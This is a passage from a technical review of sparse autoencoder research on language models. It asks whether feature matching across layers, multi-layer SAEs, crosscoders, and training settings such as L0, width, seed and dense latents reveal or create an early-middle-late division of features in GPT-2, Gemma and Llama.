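When Cho and colleagues matched individual latents instead of subspaces, they found the same break at the start but very different results after it. They counted a latent as changed if no latent in the next layer had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.3 to its own.

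| Transition | Changed latents, GPT-2 small | Changed latents, Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 86.8% | 82.8% |
| 1 to 2 | 16.0% | 51.9% |
| Later | 30 to 40% | under 5% |

Measured by subspaces, GPT-2 hardly changes after its first layer, while Gemma keeps changing throughout. But GPT-2 changes more when measured by latents, replacing about a third of its features at each later layer, while Gemma replaces almost none.

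Both results can be true. The 50 main directions of a dictionary can stay the same while many of its individual latents appear and disappear, which would fit GPT-2. In Gemma, the lenient threshold probably matters more. A cosine similarity of 0.3 corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees, so two directions can be far apart and still count as a match. If every latent turned by 40 degrees at each layer, the change would be gradual but fairly fast, and the subspaces would drift apart even though the count of changed latents would be zero.

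The lenient similarity threshold of 0.3 makes the break at the start more convincing, because more than 80 percent of the latents in layer 0 have no match even within about 73 degrees. It also makes the matches in later layers less convincing, since some may be due to chance. Cho and colleagues chose 0.3 because it is three times the average similarity of a random pair, but the procedure picks the best of 24,576 candidates in GPT-2. If the similarities of random pairs average 0.1 and vary as much as those of randomly oriented vectors in 768 dimensions, the best candidate should reach about 0.26 by chance.

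Single-token latents are preserved better across the first transition than other latents are. Their similarity to their best match in the next layer is 10.7 standard deviations above that of random pairs, compared with 4.0 for the rest. Yet in GPT-2 the number of latents that pass the strict single-token rule drops from 331 to 17 over the same transition. Some of the missing features are probably still present in the next layer, with roughly the same direction, but now respond to a second token strongly enough to fail the rule.

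### Following latents from layer to layer

A decoder direction can change while the latent keeps responding to the same text. Balcells and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 small, using the same public SAEs as Cho and colleagues but comparing when latents are active. They ran 10 million tokens through the model and calculated the correlation between the activations of every pair of latents in adjacent layers, about six billion pairs. They counted a latent as passed through if its correlation with some latent in the next layer was at least 0.95.

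By this standard, more than half of the latents disappear at each layer, and more than half of those in the next layer are new. In the later layers, the fraction rises to 80 percent. So turnover is highest near the output, whereas Cho and colleagues found the greatest change right after the input. One latent that Balcells and colleagues traced, for the word "panic", has a close counterpart at every layer from 0 to 5. The correlation is 0.97 even across the transition where 86.8 percent of directions lack a match.

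If that latent is typical, much of GPT-2's cliff is a change in how the model encodes information, while the features themselves persist. Balcells and colleagues found comparing decoder directions less useful, partly because the residual stream may reorganise between layers, "slowly (or even disruptively?)", while the features keep their meaning. One example can't show how common this is, but it could be measured by checking how many of the directions without a match at the first transition still have a partner that is active on the same tokens.

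The high turnover in later layers also calls for some caution, because 0.95 is a demanding threshold. An experimenter chose it by looking at pairs of latents with their GPT-3.5 descriptions, judging whether the two meant the same thing, and raising or lowering the threshold after each answer. Those descriptions can be wrong. GPT-3.5 described one latent for the words "pad" and "pads" as "words related to padding or cushioning", though it correlates at 0.99 with its counterpart in the next layer. A judge who trusts such descriptions will reject good matches and set the threshold too high.

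A latent that disappears from the dictionary may also still exist in the model. If the next SAE failed to capture it, it should appear in the part of the residual stream that the SAE doesn't reconstruct. Balcells and colleagues looked there, along the latent's old decoder direction, and saw no evidence of it. They suggest that the missing features have split or merged. But their check wouldn't detect a feature that had moved to a new direction, which seems to happen at the first transition.

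Some of their examples do look like splitting. A latent at layer 2 responds to the word "evidence" in court cases, economics and science, and a related one at layer 4 responds to it only in court cases. Similarly, a latent at layer 5 responds to "special" in several contexts, and a related one at layer 7 responds only to "Special" in the job titles of law enforcement officials. This kind of specialisation gradually makes features depend less on single tokens and more on context.

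### A gap below layer 10

Balagansky and colleagues matched latents across all the layers of Gemma-2-2B and found what first looked like a border in the middle of the model. They began by rescaling each latent's weights by its activation threshold, because vectors in the residual stream grow longer with depth and the thresholds grow with them. They then paired every latent in one layer with exactly one latent in the next, choosing the pairing that minimised the total squared difference between the SAEs' weights. Finally, they used GPT-4o mini to assess whether paired latents had the same meaning, based on their Neuronpedia descriptions.

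Almost no pairs had the same meaning in the early layers, and the number that did began to rise only after layer 10. A reader who saw only this curve might conclude that the model reorganises its features around layer 10.

Balagansky and colleagues mainly attribute the gap to the uneven L0 of the early SAEs. An SAE with 141 active latents per token can't pair up neatly with one that has 59. When they switched to SAEs with similar L0 at every layer, they could predict each layer's vectors from the previous layer's much more accurately. That is good evidence that the SAEs' settings create part of the gap. But the settings can't explain all of it, because pairs with the same meaning are still rare from layer 5 to layer 10, where L0 stays between 68 and 77. Some of the remainder may come from the latents' descriptions, since Balagansky and colleagues suspect that early latents more often respond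 to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to describe. A second measure, how often paired latents are active together, is also low in the early layers but doesn't fall to zero.

The one-to-one rule may contribute too. If three latents at layer 4 merge into one at layer 5, two of them have to be matched with unrelated latents. Cho and colleagues let several latents share a match and found that, in the same model, fewer than 5 percent of latents change after the first few layers.

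Balagansky and colleagues ran a test very close to that of starting from different layers, but only above layer 10. They matched the latents of layers 10, 12 and 20 with those of all later layers and had GPT-4o mini compare the descriptions. From each starting point, similarity declines gradually and remains substantial for about five layers. If there were a border at layer 16, similarity would have dropped sharply after six layers when starting from layer 10, and after four when starting from layer 12. Three starting points can't rule out a small step, but the result is what we would expect if features were replaced gradually.

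### A three-part pattern in where features come from

The closest thing to direct evidence for three stages comes from *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers. To infer where each active latent came from, the paper finds the most similar decoder direction in each of three other SAEs: those for the previous layer's residual stream, the current layer's MLP and the current layer's attention. If the match from the earlier residual stream is active on the same text, the feature was probably there already. If only the MLP match is active, the MLP probably created it. If none of the three is active, the paper classifies the latent as coming "from nowhere".

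In Gemma-2-2B, the mix of origins falls into three parts:

- Up to layer 5, many latents have no clear origin.
- From layer 6 to layer 15, the mix is fairly stable.
- From layer 16 on, a growing share comes from the previous layer, and after layer 18 the MLPs create fewer new ones.

These would be reasonable borders for early, middle and late layers, but they are approximate because Laptev and colleagues read them off a plot. The third part also starts where a trend begins, so the curve bends at layer 16 rather than jumping. The other border, layer 5, is exactly where L0 stabilizes in the standard Gemma SAEs. Laptev and colleagues used SAEs from the same suite and of the same size, so uneven L0 may have left some early latents without a match and put them in the group "from nowhere". Repeating the analysis with SAEs of equal L0 would show how much of the first part remains.

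Even if the three parts are real, they describe where features come from, not what those features are about. A middle layer whose MLP keeps creating new token-level features would look the same in this analysis as one whose MLP creates abstract ones.

All three groups studied Gemma-2-2B with SAEs from the same suite, but they found the main change at different depths. Cho and colleagues place it in the first two transitions, Balagansky and colleagues around layer 10, and Laptev and colleagues at layers 5 and 15. If there were a real border, different methods might well give different sizes for it, but they should give more similar positions than these. It is therefore more likely that Gemma changes gradually after the first few layers and that each method is sensitive to a different part of the change.

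### Does a feature have a fixed layer?

When latents are matched between separate SAEs, it is never entirely clear whether a difference between layers comes from the model or from the matching. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, avoided this problem by training one SAE on all layers at once. They treated the vector at each layer as a separate training example, so the same latent can be active at layer 2, at layer 20 or at both. Most of their models come from Pythia, a family of open models, and have 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

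Lawson and colleagues found that most latents are active at several layers over a large sample of text. On any single token, a latent is usually active at only one layer, and that layer varies from token to token. They had expected a latent to switch on at some layer and stay on, because the residual stream carries information forward.

They measured how widely each latent's activity is spread over the layers, as a percentage of the spread for all latents together. The figure would be 0 if every latent were active at only one layer, and 100 if every latent were equally active at all layers. They found values between 54 and 88 percent, generally higher in the larger models. For a single token, a latent's spread is only about 1 to 10 percent of its spread over all tokens.

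Stages would have produced much lower values. If a model had three equal stages, and each latent were spread evenly over one stage and active nowhere else, the figure would be at most 11 percent. With two such stages, it would be at most 25 percent. So the latents in these models are regularly active on both sides of any boundary one might draw between early, middle and late layers. A figure below 100 percent does mean that some latents are mostly active early and others mostly late, but these tendencies are loose.

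There are two reasons to be careful with this result. First, a shared dictionary has a limited number of latents for all layers, so it may reuse a direction at two depths where the model uses it for different things. Second, Lawson and colleagues measured when a latent is active, and the same direction at layer 3 and layer 20 need not represent the same property. One could check this by describing, separately for each layer, the texts that activate a latent.

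The other is that the residual stream may reorganise with depth, as it seems to in GPT-2's first layer. A feature that moves to a new direction would then need a new latent, so the latents would seem more tied to particular layers than the features are. Lawson and colleagues tried to correct for this with the tuned lens, a learned transformation that translates each layer's vectors into the form used at the last layer. They expected latents to spread over more layers. The spread for single tokens grew somewhat, but the overall spread fell to around 40 percent, which is still well above what separate stages would produce.

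Abrupt changes in single tokens can look gradual when averaged. A latent that is active at only one layer for a given token appears and disappears suddenly, but that layer differs between tokens, so the average over many tokens changes smoothly with depth. If models have stages at all, different tokens may go through them at different layers, in which case no single set of boundaries would apply to the whole model.

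*Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) describes crosscoders as a variant of SAEs that Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024 to study features shared between layers and track them through the model. A crosscoder takes activations from several layers and reconstructs them all from one set of latents. Each latent has a separate decoder direction for each layer, so a single latent can represent a feature whose direction changes from layer to layer, which is not possible with separate SAEs or a multi-layer SAE.

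The drawback of a crosscoder is that each latent has only one activation per token for all the layers combined. Lawson and colleagues rejected a similar design because it would not let them plot a latent's activity across layers. The length of a latent's decoder vector at each layer still indicates where in the model the feature is present. Plotting the first and last layers where each latent is present would directly test for stages, provided that the plot included a crosscoder trained on a randomly initialised model for comparison. Many latents should begin or end at the same few layers if the model has stages, and at layers spread throughout the model if it changes gradually.

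## Can the way a sparse autoencoder is trained create the division?

Any SAE distorts the activations it reconstructs, but the distortion can create a false division between layers only if it varies with depth. Suppose that half the features at every layer are token-level, and that SAE training inflates this share. If it adds 20 percentage points at every layer, the measured share is 70 percent throughout, which is wrong but shows no division. If it adds 20 points at the first layer and none at the last, the measured share falls from 70 to 50 percent, though the true share is constant.

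Training could create the division if researchers use different settings at different layers. It could also do so with identical settings, because the residual stream changes with depth and the same setting may suit one layer better than another.

### Too few or too many active latents

An SAE with a low L0 has to use its few active latents to represent whatever makes up most of the vector. Near the input, that is the current token's embedding, so most of the active latents should represent token identity, and weaker contextual features end up in the reconstruction error. In later layers, the vector contains more information added by earlier layers, so the same number of latents should cover more of the context. A low L0 could therefore exaggerate a real difference between layers. If contextual features are weak at layer 3 and strong at layer 15, the SAE at layer 3 may miss them entirely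 while the one at layer 15 finds them. Training SAEs with several values of L0 on every layer would show whether the difference shrinks as L0 rises.

Training an SAE for a low L0 also encourages it to merge features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) illustrates this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes separately. A small SAE can learn six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and use two of them for a blue square. A larger SAE can learn nine, one for each combination, and use only one. The nine latents are sparser but match the network less well. In text, a merged latent might respond to "court" only in sports reports. Whether a labeller called it token-level would depend on how much attention they paid to the word rather than the topic.

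If L0 is too high, the SAE can use more latents than it needs, and there may be many equally good ways to use the extra ones. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured this at layer 7 of GPT-2 with TopK SAEs. They call a latent unstable if it reappears in at most 5 percent of the SAEs trained from other random seeds. Raising L0 from 32 to 80 increased the variance explained from 86.2 to 90.2 percent, but also the share of unstable latents from 5.3 to 11.8 percent. Unstable latents respond mostly to surface patterns such as word fragments, so a layer whose SAE has an unnecessarily high L0 might look more token-level. But Gao and colleagues found that a higher L0 made latents harder to explain by token patterns, which suggests the opposite bias. The direction of the bias probably depends on how one measures token dependence.

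Using the same L0 at every layer doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. In *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, the activations of small BERT models were sparsest near the input and output, so an L0 that suits the middle layers would be too high at both ends. But we can't use the paper's measure to choose the right L0 for each layer, because on synthetic data it matched the true number of active features only for values below about 20.

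Uneven settings across layers are easier to spot. L0 in the standard Gemma-2-2B SAEs is erratic below layer 5, then fairly steady almost to the top. This could make the early part of a profile uneven, but it can't explain a trend that continues through the whole model.

### How width changes the units

When researchers give an SAE more latents, some of the original latents split into several. Bricken and colleagues found that a single latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, became three in a larger SAE: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII characters. If splitting were the only change, a larger SAE would be a more detailed version of a smaller one.

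Leask and colleagues tested this with eight SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with widths from 768 to 98,304, and two for Gemma-2-2B. They inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. Some latents reduced the error, which meant they added information the smaller SAE lacked, while others increased it because they duplicated what the smaller SAE already represented. In GPT-2, latents tended to reduce the error if their cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. The smaller SAEs were therefore missing some features entirely, as well as combining others.

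A different problem with larger dictionaries is that a single latent can combine several concepts. Leask and colleagues trained one SAE on the decoder directions of another and found that many latents broke down into simpler parts. A latent for "Einstein", for example, broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. They conclude that SAEs don't find a canonical set of units, meaning one that is unique, complete and made of indivisible parts.

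The share of a layer's features that look token-level therefore depends on the dictionary's width. The "Einstein" latent looks token-level, but the parts that could replace it in a narrower dictionary look abstract, even though the model and layer are the same. The experiments don't show whether the effect of width varies with depth, because most used a single layer.

Results from Cho and colleagues hint that dictionary size affects the division. In GPT-2, the share of latents that pass their strict single-token rule rose from 0.8 to 1.48 percent as the dictionary grew from 4 to 32 times the model's dimension. In the widest dictionaries, 91 percent of these latents are in layer 0. If they are similarly concentrated in the narrower ones, most of the token-level latents added by widening the dictionary are near the input, which increases the difference between early and later layers. Widening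 doesn't seem to reverse the trend across layers, at least in Gemma-2-2B, where Boggust and colleagues found the same trend in their descriptions with 16,000 and 65,000 latents.

Wider dictionaries also have more feature absorption. Paulo and Belrose explain it in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* with the example of one latent for words that start with L and another for the token "lion". Both should be active on "lion", but the SAE can use one fewer active latent if the "lion" latent also carries the information about the first letter. The general latent then fails to activate on "lion".

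Absorption could hide abstract features in the same way. If the "lion" latent also absorbs "is an animal", a labeller sees a token-level latent and misses the abstract part. This should happen most where there are strong token latents, which probably means the early layers. SAEs could plausibly exaggerate the division this way, but confirming it would require measuring absorption at every layer. Paulo and Belrose found no sign of absorption in their SAEs, though these were trained on MLP outputs and the existing measure was designed mainly for the residual stream.

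### Activation functions and training text

A TopK SAE has to use a fixed number of latents for every vector, even near the input, where the vector may be little more than an embedding. A JumpReLU SAE can use fewer there, so the two kinds of SAE could differ more at some depths than at others.

Different ways of training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) produce different dictionaries. The table gives results from Gerasimov and colleagues for GPT-2 at layer 7, with 16,384 latents and similar L0. A latent is stable if it reappears in at least 95 percent of the SAEs trained from other seeds.

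| Activation function | L0 | Variance explained | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

If unstable latents mostly respond to surface patterns, a TopK dictionary should contain more surface-pattern latents than a ReLU one. We can't tell from a single layer whether the excess is larger near the input, but comparing a layer-by-layer ReLU profile from one model with a TopK profile from another is clearly risky.

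The content of the training text is less likely to create a difference between layers, because researchers normally use the same text for every layer. Too much legal text, for example, would produce too many legal features in all of them. The amount of text could matter more, because rare features take longer to learn. If contextual features are rarer than token-level ones, and deep layers have more of them, an SAE trained on too little text would miss more contextual features in those layers. The deep layers would then look more token-level than they are, and the division would look weaker.

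Training on more text also doesn't make the dictionary fully stable. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share of the dictionary fell at first, then levelled off at about 8 percent. They also cite evidence that SAEs are more reproducible when trained on text the model itself generated, perhaps because outside text is partly unfamiliar to the model. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly concludes that an SAE can function well without learning reproducible features.

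### Changing only the seed

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on the same MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random starting weights. They matched latents between the two SAEs by encoder direction, then again by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42 percent of the latents were shared. In a larger SAE for Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 percent. Even with nine SAEs for the Pythia layer, about 35 percent of the latents in any one had no counterpart in the other eight.

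Earlier results suggested less dependence on the random seed. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports that training at layers 2, 6 and 10 gave similar results with two different seeds. Paulo and Belrose point out that earlier work on GPT-2 used ReLU and smaller dictionaries, and they also found more overlap between seeds when they used ReLU.

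A different seed replaces individual latents, but it shouldn't change the mix of types at each depth much, because random differences average out over thousands of latents. Seed dependence matters for the depth profile if the seed-dependent latents are of a particular type and more common at particular depths, and both seem to be true in GPT-2.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 and had a language model describe the latents of one of them. The word "substring" appears in 38.9 percent of descriptions of unstable latents and 11.3 percent of descriptions of stable ones. For "phrase" the figures are 4.1 and 32.0 percent. They also measured the unstable share at several depths and widths:

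| Model | Layer | 16,384 latents | 32,768 latents | 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4 | 21.9% | 16.1% | 8.8% |
| GPT-2 | 7 | 8.0% | 6.6% | 5.1% |
| GPT-2 | 10 | 3.1% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| Pythia-160M | 4 | 13.6% | 10.9% | 4.9% |
| Pythia-160M | 7 | 6.2% | 9.6% | 46.8% |
| Pythia-160M | 10 | 6.4% | 7.7% | 11.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 7 | 4.2% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 12 | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
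| Gemma-2-2B | 18 | 0.5% | 0.8% | 2.0% |

To estimate how much of a slope the unstable latents might add, suppose that the "substring" rates from layer 7 hold at every layer of GPT-2 and that all other latents behave like stable ones. With the narrowest dictionary, about 17 percent of descriptions at layer 4 would then mention substrings, compared with about 12 percent at layer 10. This 5-point difference would come entirely from layer 4 having more unstable latents. With the widest dictionary, the difference would be just over 1 point. In Gemma-2-2B, the unstable share is too small to produce even a 2-point difference.

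The unstable latents do partly reflect the model. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the subspace they together span is much the same across seeds, so each SAE seems to divide the same region differently. They reproduced this with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where they knew the true features. SAEs reliably recovered 80 features that pointed in general directions, but the latents for another 20 features, which shared a plane, reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The number of latents in such a region therefore depends on how the SAE divided it, even if the region itself is part of the model.

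Counting feature types again among stable latents only would therefore be a good check on any depth profile. It should also help separate learned features from those that come from the architecture, because the share of stable latents fell sharply when Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2.

Seeds also affect comparisons between layers. Paulo and Belrose learned from the Gemma Scope team that every SAE in the collection started from the same seed, so latent 500 at layer 5 and latent 500 at layer 6 of the same model may have begun with identical weights. They warn that Balagansky and colleagues' success in matching latents between layers probably depends on this. The same concern applies to the finding that fewer than 5 percent of Gemma-2-2B's latents change at later transitions. A shared starting point could make neighbouring layers look more alike than they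 are and hide a real border between them. Repeating the comparisons with a different seed for each layer would show whether it does.

### One model, two families of autoencoder

Comparing depth profiles from different SAEs for the same model is the clearest way to see whether training choices affect the division. Cho and colleagues have the data for this, although they were mainly interested in whether single-token latents matter to the model's output. They analysed 3.9 million latents in six models, using three families of SAEs. The first family combines Gemma Scope with the public GPT-2 SAEs, the second is Llama Scope, and the third is a set of community SAEs. The community SAEs use BatchTopK, which keeps the largest activations across a batch of tokens, so the number of active latents can vary from token to token.

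They couldn't use their strict rule, which is based on the tokens that activate a latent, for every family. Llama Scope's SAEs were trained with TopK and then converted to JumpReLU, and the conversion changes the distribution of activations. To compare families, they used the decoder-based rule they had applied to Gemma-2-2B. That rule can select at most 1 percent of the latents in each layer.

Because of this ceiling, the rule can't measure how common single-token latents are at different layers. A count near 1 percent provides very little information, but a low count suggests that few of the candidates met the rule's other requirement, a cosine similarity above 0.2 to at least one token embedding.

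The ceiling undermines the paper's conclusion that the share of single-token latents is insensitive to the activation function. Cho and colleagues compared eight SAE architectures at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and most gave shares between 0.92 and 0.99 percent, which are too close to the ceiling to reveal a difference. The two exceptions, at 0.38 and 0.42 percent, suggest that training choices do matter.

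The next table shows the percentage of latents that pass this rule at selected layers, calculated from the paper's counts. The Gemma Scope dictionaries have 16,384 latents per layer and the BatchTopK ones have 32,768.

| Layer | Gemma-2-2B, Gemma Scope | Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | Gemma-3-1B, Gemma Scope | Gemma-3-1B, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
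| 5 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.08 |
| 8 | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.10 |
| 12 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| 16 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| 24 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.49 |

In Gemma-2-2B, the two families agree fairly well from layer 12 upwards and disagree mainly near the input. In Gemma-3-1B, their profiles have different shapes across the whole model. The BatchTopK profile is high at the input, very low at layer 5 and rises again towards the output, much as we would expect from the early-middle-late division. The Gemma Scope profile is high almost everywhere after the first few layers. The shares differ by a factor of 11 at layer 5 and by a factor of 1.5 at layer 20.

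A depth-dependent effect like this could create or hide a division. The ceiling may have flattened the Gemma Scope profile, but it can't explain why the BatchTopK counts are so low between layers 3 and 10. We can't tell from the result which profile is more accurate, or which training choice is responsible, because the families also differ in width and other details of training. The result also covers only latents that point towards a token embedding, and many token-level latents may not point towards one.

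### The 46-fold gap

Cho and colleagues report that single-token latents are 46 times as common in Gemma Scope's SAEs for Gemma-2-9B as in Llama Scope's for Llama-3.1-8B. Taken at face value, this difference would rule out any meaningful comparison of token-level features between the two families.

Most of the gap comes from how Cho and colleagues detected these latents. The figure is based on the strict activation rule, which requires a latent's second-strongest activation to be at least 30 percent below its strongest. In the Llama Scope SAEs, that difference is at most 17 percent, so practically no latent can pass. The underlying counts may also be tiny. If prevalence was calculated as it was for GPT-2, by dividing the count for the whole model by the width of one layer's dictionary, the gap is between about 23 latents in Gemma and one in Llama.

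The decoder-based rule finds 3,759 single-token latents in Gemma-2-9B (0.55 percent of all latents) and 2,872 in Llama-3.1-8B (0.27 percent), which shrinks the 46-fold gap to a factor of two. The ceiling limits both counts, so even this smaller gap isn't a reliable measure of the difference in prevalence. In the first six layers, Llama has the higher share, at 0.88 percent against Gemma's 0.77. It falls behind in later layers and has only one single-token latent at the last layer, while Gemma's counts rise again from 42 in the middle to 141 at the top.

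Tied embeddings would explain the difference in the last layers. Gemma uses the same matrix for its input and output embeddings, while Llama uses separate ones. The rule compares decoder directions with the input embedding, so it detects latents that promote tokens in Gemma but misses them in Llama. The depth profiles would then differ between the models even if the SAEs had been trained the same way.

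### Removing single-token latents

To find out whether single-token latents matter, Cho and colleagues removed them one at a time. They ran 4,096 sequences of web text through each model, subtracted a latent's contribution wherever it was active, and recorded the change in the model's score for that latent's token. For comparison, they removed other latents from the same SAE whose average activation was within a factor of two. They did this at all 208 layers covered by seven combinations of model and SAE family:

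| Model | SAE family | Layers where single-token latents did significantly more damage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Gemma Scope | 26 of 26 |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Gemma Scope | 42 of 42 |
| Gemma-3-1B | Gemma Scope | 9 of 26 |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama Scope | 31 of 32 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | Llama Scope | 28 of 32 |

That makes 178 of 208 layers after correcting for the number of tests. But the typical effect is very small. In Gemma-2-2B with Gemma Scope, the median change in the token's score is −0.0024, so a minority of latents accounts for most of the average damage.

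In Gemma-2-2B, the average damage rises with depth under both families. From the first quarter of the layers to the last, it goes from 0.020 to 0.262 with Gemma Scope and from 0.006 to 0.182 with BatchTopK. The rise is almost perfectly regular with BatchTopK, where the rank correlation between depth and damage is 0.97, and quite uneven with Gemma Scope, where it is 0.70. Someone could see steps in the Gemma Scope curve and conclude that the model has stages, but the BatchTopK curve for the same model climbs steadily.

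The agreement on direction suggests that the rise comes from the model, though the model need not have learned it. With tied embeddings, a latent that points towards a token's embedding directly raises that token's score, and when the latent is removed near the output, few layers remain that could compensate.

Llama-3.1-8B, which doesn't tie its embeddings, shows the opposite trend. The damage peaks at 1.83 in layer 1 and drops to 0.11 by layer 30, and the rank correlation between depth and damage is about −0.50. The peak may be due more to the directions of these latents than to their being single-token. At layer 1, removing the other latents whose directions were most similar to the same embeddings did 69 percent as much damage.

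Llama Scope may not be the cause of the reversal. Cho and colleagues used its SAEs only on Llama-3.1-8B and on DeepSeek-R1-8B, which has the same dimensions, so any difference between Llama Scope and the other families could be a difference between the models. This also affects their claim that Llama Scope's latents are "locally redundant". They read the residual stream through the unembedding before and after removing each latent, and checked whether the token's rank stayed within twice its earlier value. The rank stayed within that limit for 96 to 98 percent of Llama Scope's latents, compared with 62 to 71 percent in most of the other combinations. But in a model with untied embeddings, removing a latent that points towards an input embedding may barely affect this reading, even if no other latent makes up for the loss.

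The comparisons within Gemma are more trustworthy, and their results also vary with depth. In 627 cases, both families had a latent for the same token at the same layer. Removing the BatchTopK latent lowered the token's rank by 278 places on average, and removing the Gemma Scope latent lowered it by 196. The difference was much larger in layers 0 to 18, where the average drops were 324 and 112 places, and it disappeared in the late layers.

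The activation function doesn't seem to explain the difference between Gemma Scope and the community SAEs. Cho and colleagues compared community SAEs of equal width at layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B, and removing JumpReLU latents did more damage than removing TopK ones. Gemma Scope also uses JumpReLU, but removing its latents did less damage than removing those of the community family. Even between two JumpReLU SAEs trained with different recipes, the median removal at this layer multiplied the token's rank by about 1.4 for Gemma Scope and 4.2 for the community SAE. The length of the decoder directions, the training text and the amount of training could all contribute to the difference.

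L0 also affects the damage, but only in the TopK SAEs. At the same layer, raising L0 from 25 to 100 reduced their average damage from 0.152 to 0.036. In the JumpReLU SAEs, average damage stayed near 0.04 for values of L0 from 14 to 95. Tuning L0 separately for each layer could therefore create a trend in damage across the layers of a TopK suite.

In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-3-1B, removing a single-token latent in the first quarter of the layers caused 4 to 16 times as much total disruption in later layers as removing one in the last quarter. Cho and colleagues take this as a sign that early latents anchor later processing. But in a 26-layer model, a layer in the first quarter has, on average, about nine times as many layers after it as one in the last quarter. The total would therefore be several times larger even if each later layer were disrupted equally, so the fair comparison is disruption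 per remaining layer.

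## Are dense latents part of the pattern or a by-product of training?

Many dense latents have no obvious meaning, and researchers have disagreed about whether they reflect the language model at all. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) argue that they do. The paper also reports that the dense latents of Gemma-2-2B change with depth in a familiar order, from tracking position and word class in early layers, to tracking the topic in middle layers, to controlling the output in late layers.

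Dense latents are too few to change a count of feature types by much. Sun and colleagues' figures for the last layer of Gemma-2-2B imply roughly 100 dense latents in a dictionary of 16,384. But each is active on at least a tenth of all tokens, so together they make up at least 10 of the 116 or so latents active on an average token. They matter much more in a count that weights feature types by how often they occur in text.

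### Why dense latents looked like noise

It was reasonable to suspect that dense latents were a by-product of training. An SAE is meant to learn latents that activate rarely, but dense latents activate frequently, and the texts that activate them often have nothing obvious in common. TopK and JumpReLU SAEs also tend to have more of them than Gated SAEs, an earlier design.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind, explained in *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* (2025) how training allows dense latents to form. The usual sparsity penalty is proportional to L0, which is the sum of how often each latent is active:

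$$L_0 = \sum_i p_i$$

Here *p_i* is the share of tokens on which latent *i* is active. Only the total of these shares matters, so one latent active on half of all tokens adds as much to it as 500 latents that are each active on one token in a thousand. If the dense latent reduces the reconstruction error more than those 500 do, the SAE will learn it. The same is true of TopK, which fixes the total directly.

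Smith and colleagues added a term that grows with the square of the frequency. Leaving constants aside, the penalty becomes:

$$\lambda \sum_i p_i\left(1 + \frac{p_i}{p_0}\right)$$

If *p_0* is 0.1, the penalty on a latent active on half of all tokens is six times as large as before, while the penalty on one active on a thousandth of them rises by only 1 percent. The team trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma-2-9B. The dense latents largely disappeared, and reconstruction became slightly worse at the same L0. There was no clear pattern in average interpretability when every latent counted equally, but when latents were weighted by how often they are active, the new SAEs tended to do better than standard JumpReLU ones.

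A strong enough penalty would remove dense latents whether or not the model has dense features, so their removal doesn't show that they are an artifact. Smith and colleagues raised this doubt themselves. They also suspected that the penalty might split each dense latent into several rarer ones that are just as hard to interpret. The dictionary would then have no dense latents but still contain the same information.

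Training can create dense latents when L0 is very high. Gao and colleagues point out that as L0 approaches the number of dimensions, an SAE can do well by learning the directions of greatest variance and using them on most tokens. In GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, solutions with many dense latents began to appear at an L0 of 256 and were obvious at 512. The standard SAEs for Gemma-2-2B are far from this range, with an L0 between 59 and 141 in a space of 2,304 dimensions.

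At layer 8 of GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found the same few dense latents in SAEs trained in different ways. The two densest always tracked position. One was active on about 40 percent of tokens and was stronger later in the text, and the other was active on about 35 percent and was stronger earlier. Another responded most strongly to the first token, and another to repetitive text such as a series of dates. The same latents recurred in dictionaries of different sizes, which would not happen if they were random noise.

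### Retraining without the dense subspace

Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents are a by-product of training, using layer 25, the last layer of Gemma-2-2B. They trained a TopK SAE, removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the model's activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. If training produced dense latents regardless of the data, the new SAE should have learned some in other directions, but it learned hardly any. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, the retrained SAE still had many dense ones. Dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents gave the same result. The number of dense latents also levelled off early in training, so training for longer doesn't get rid of them.

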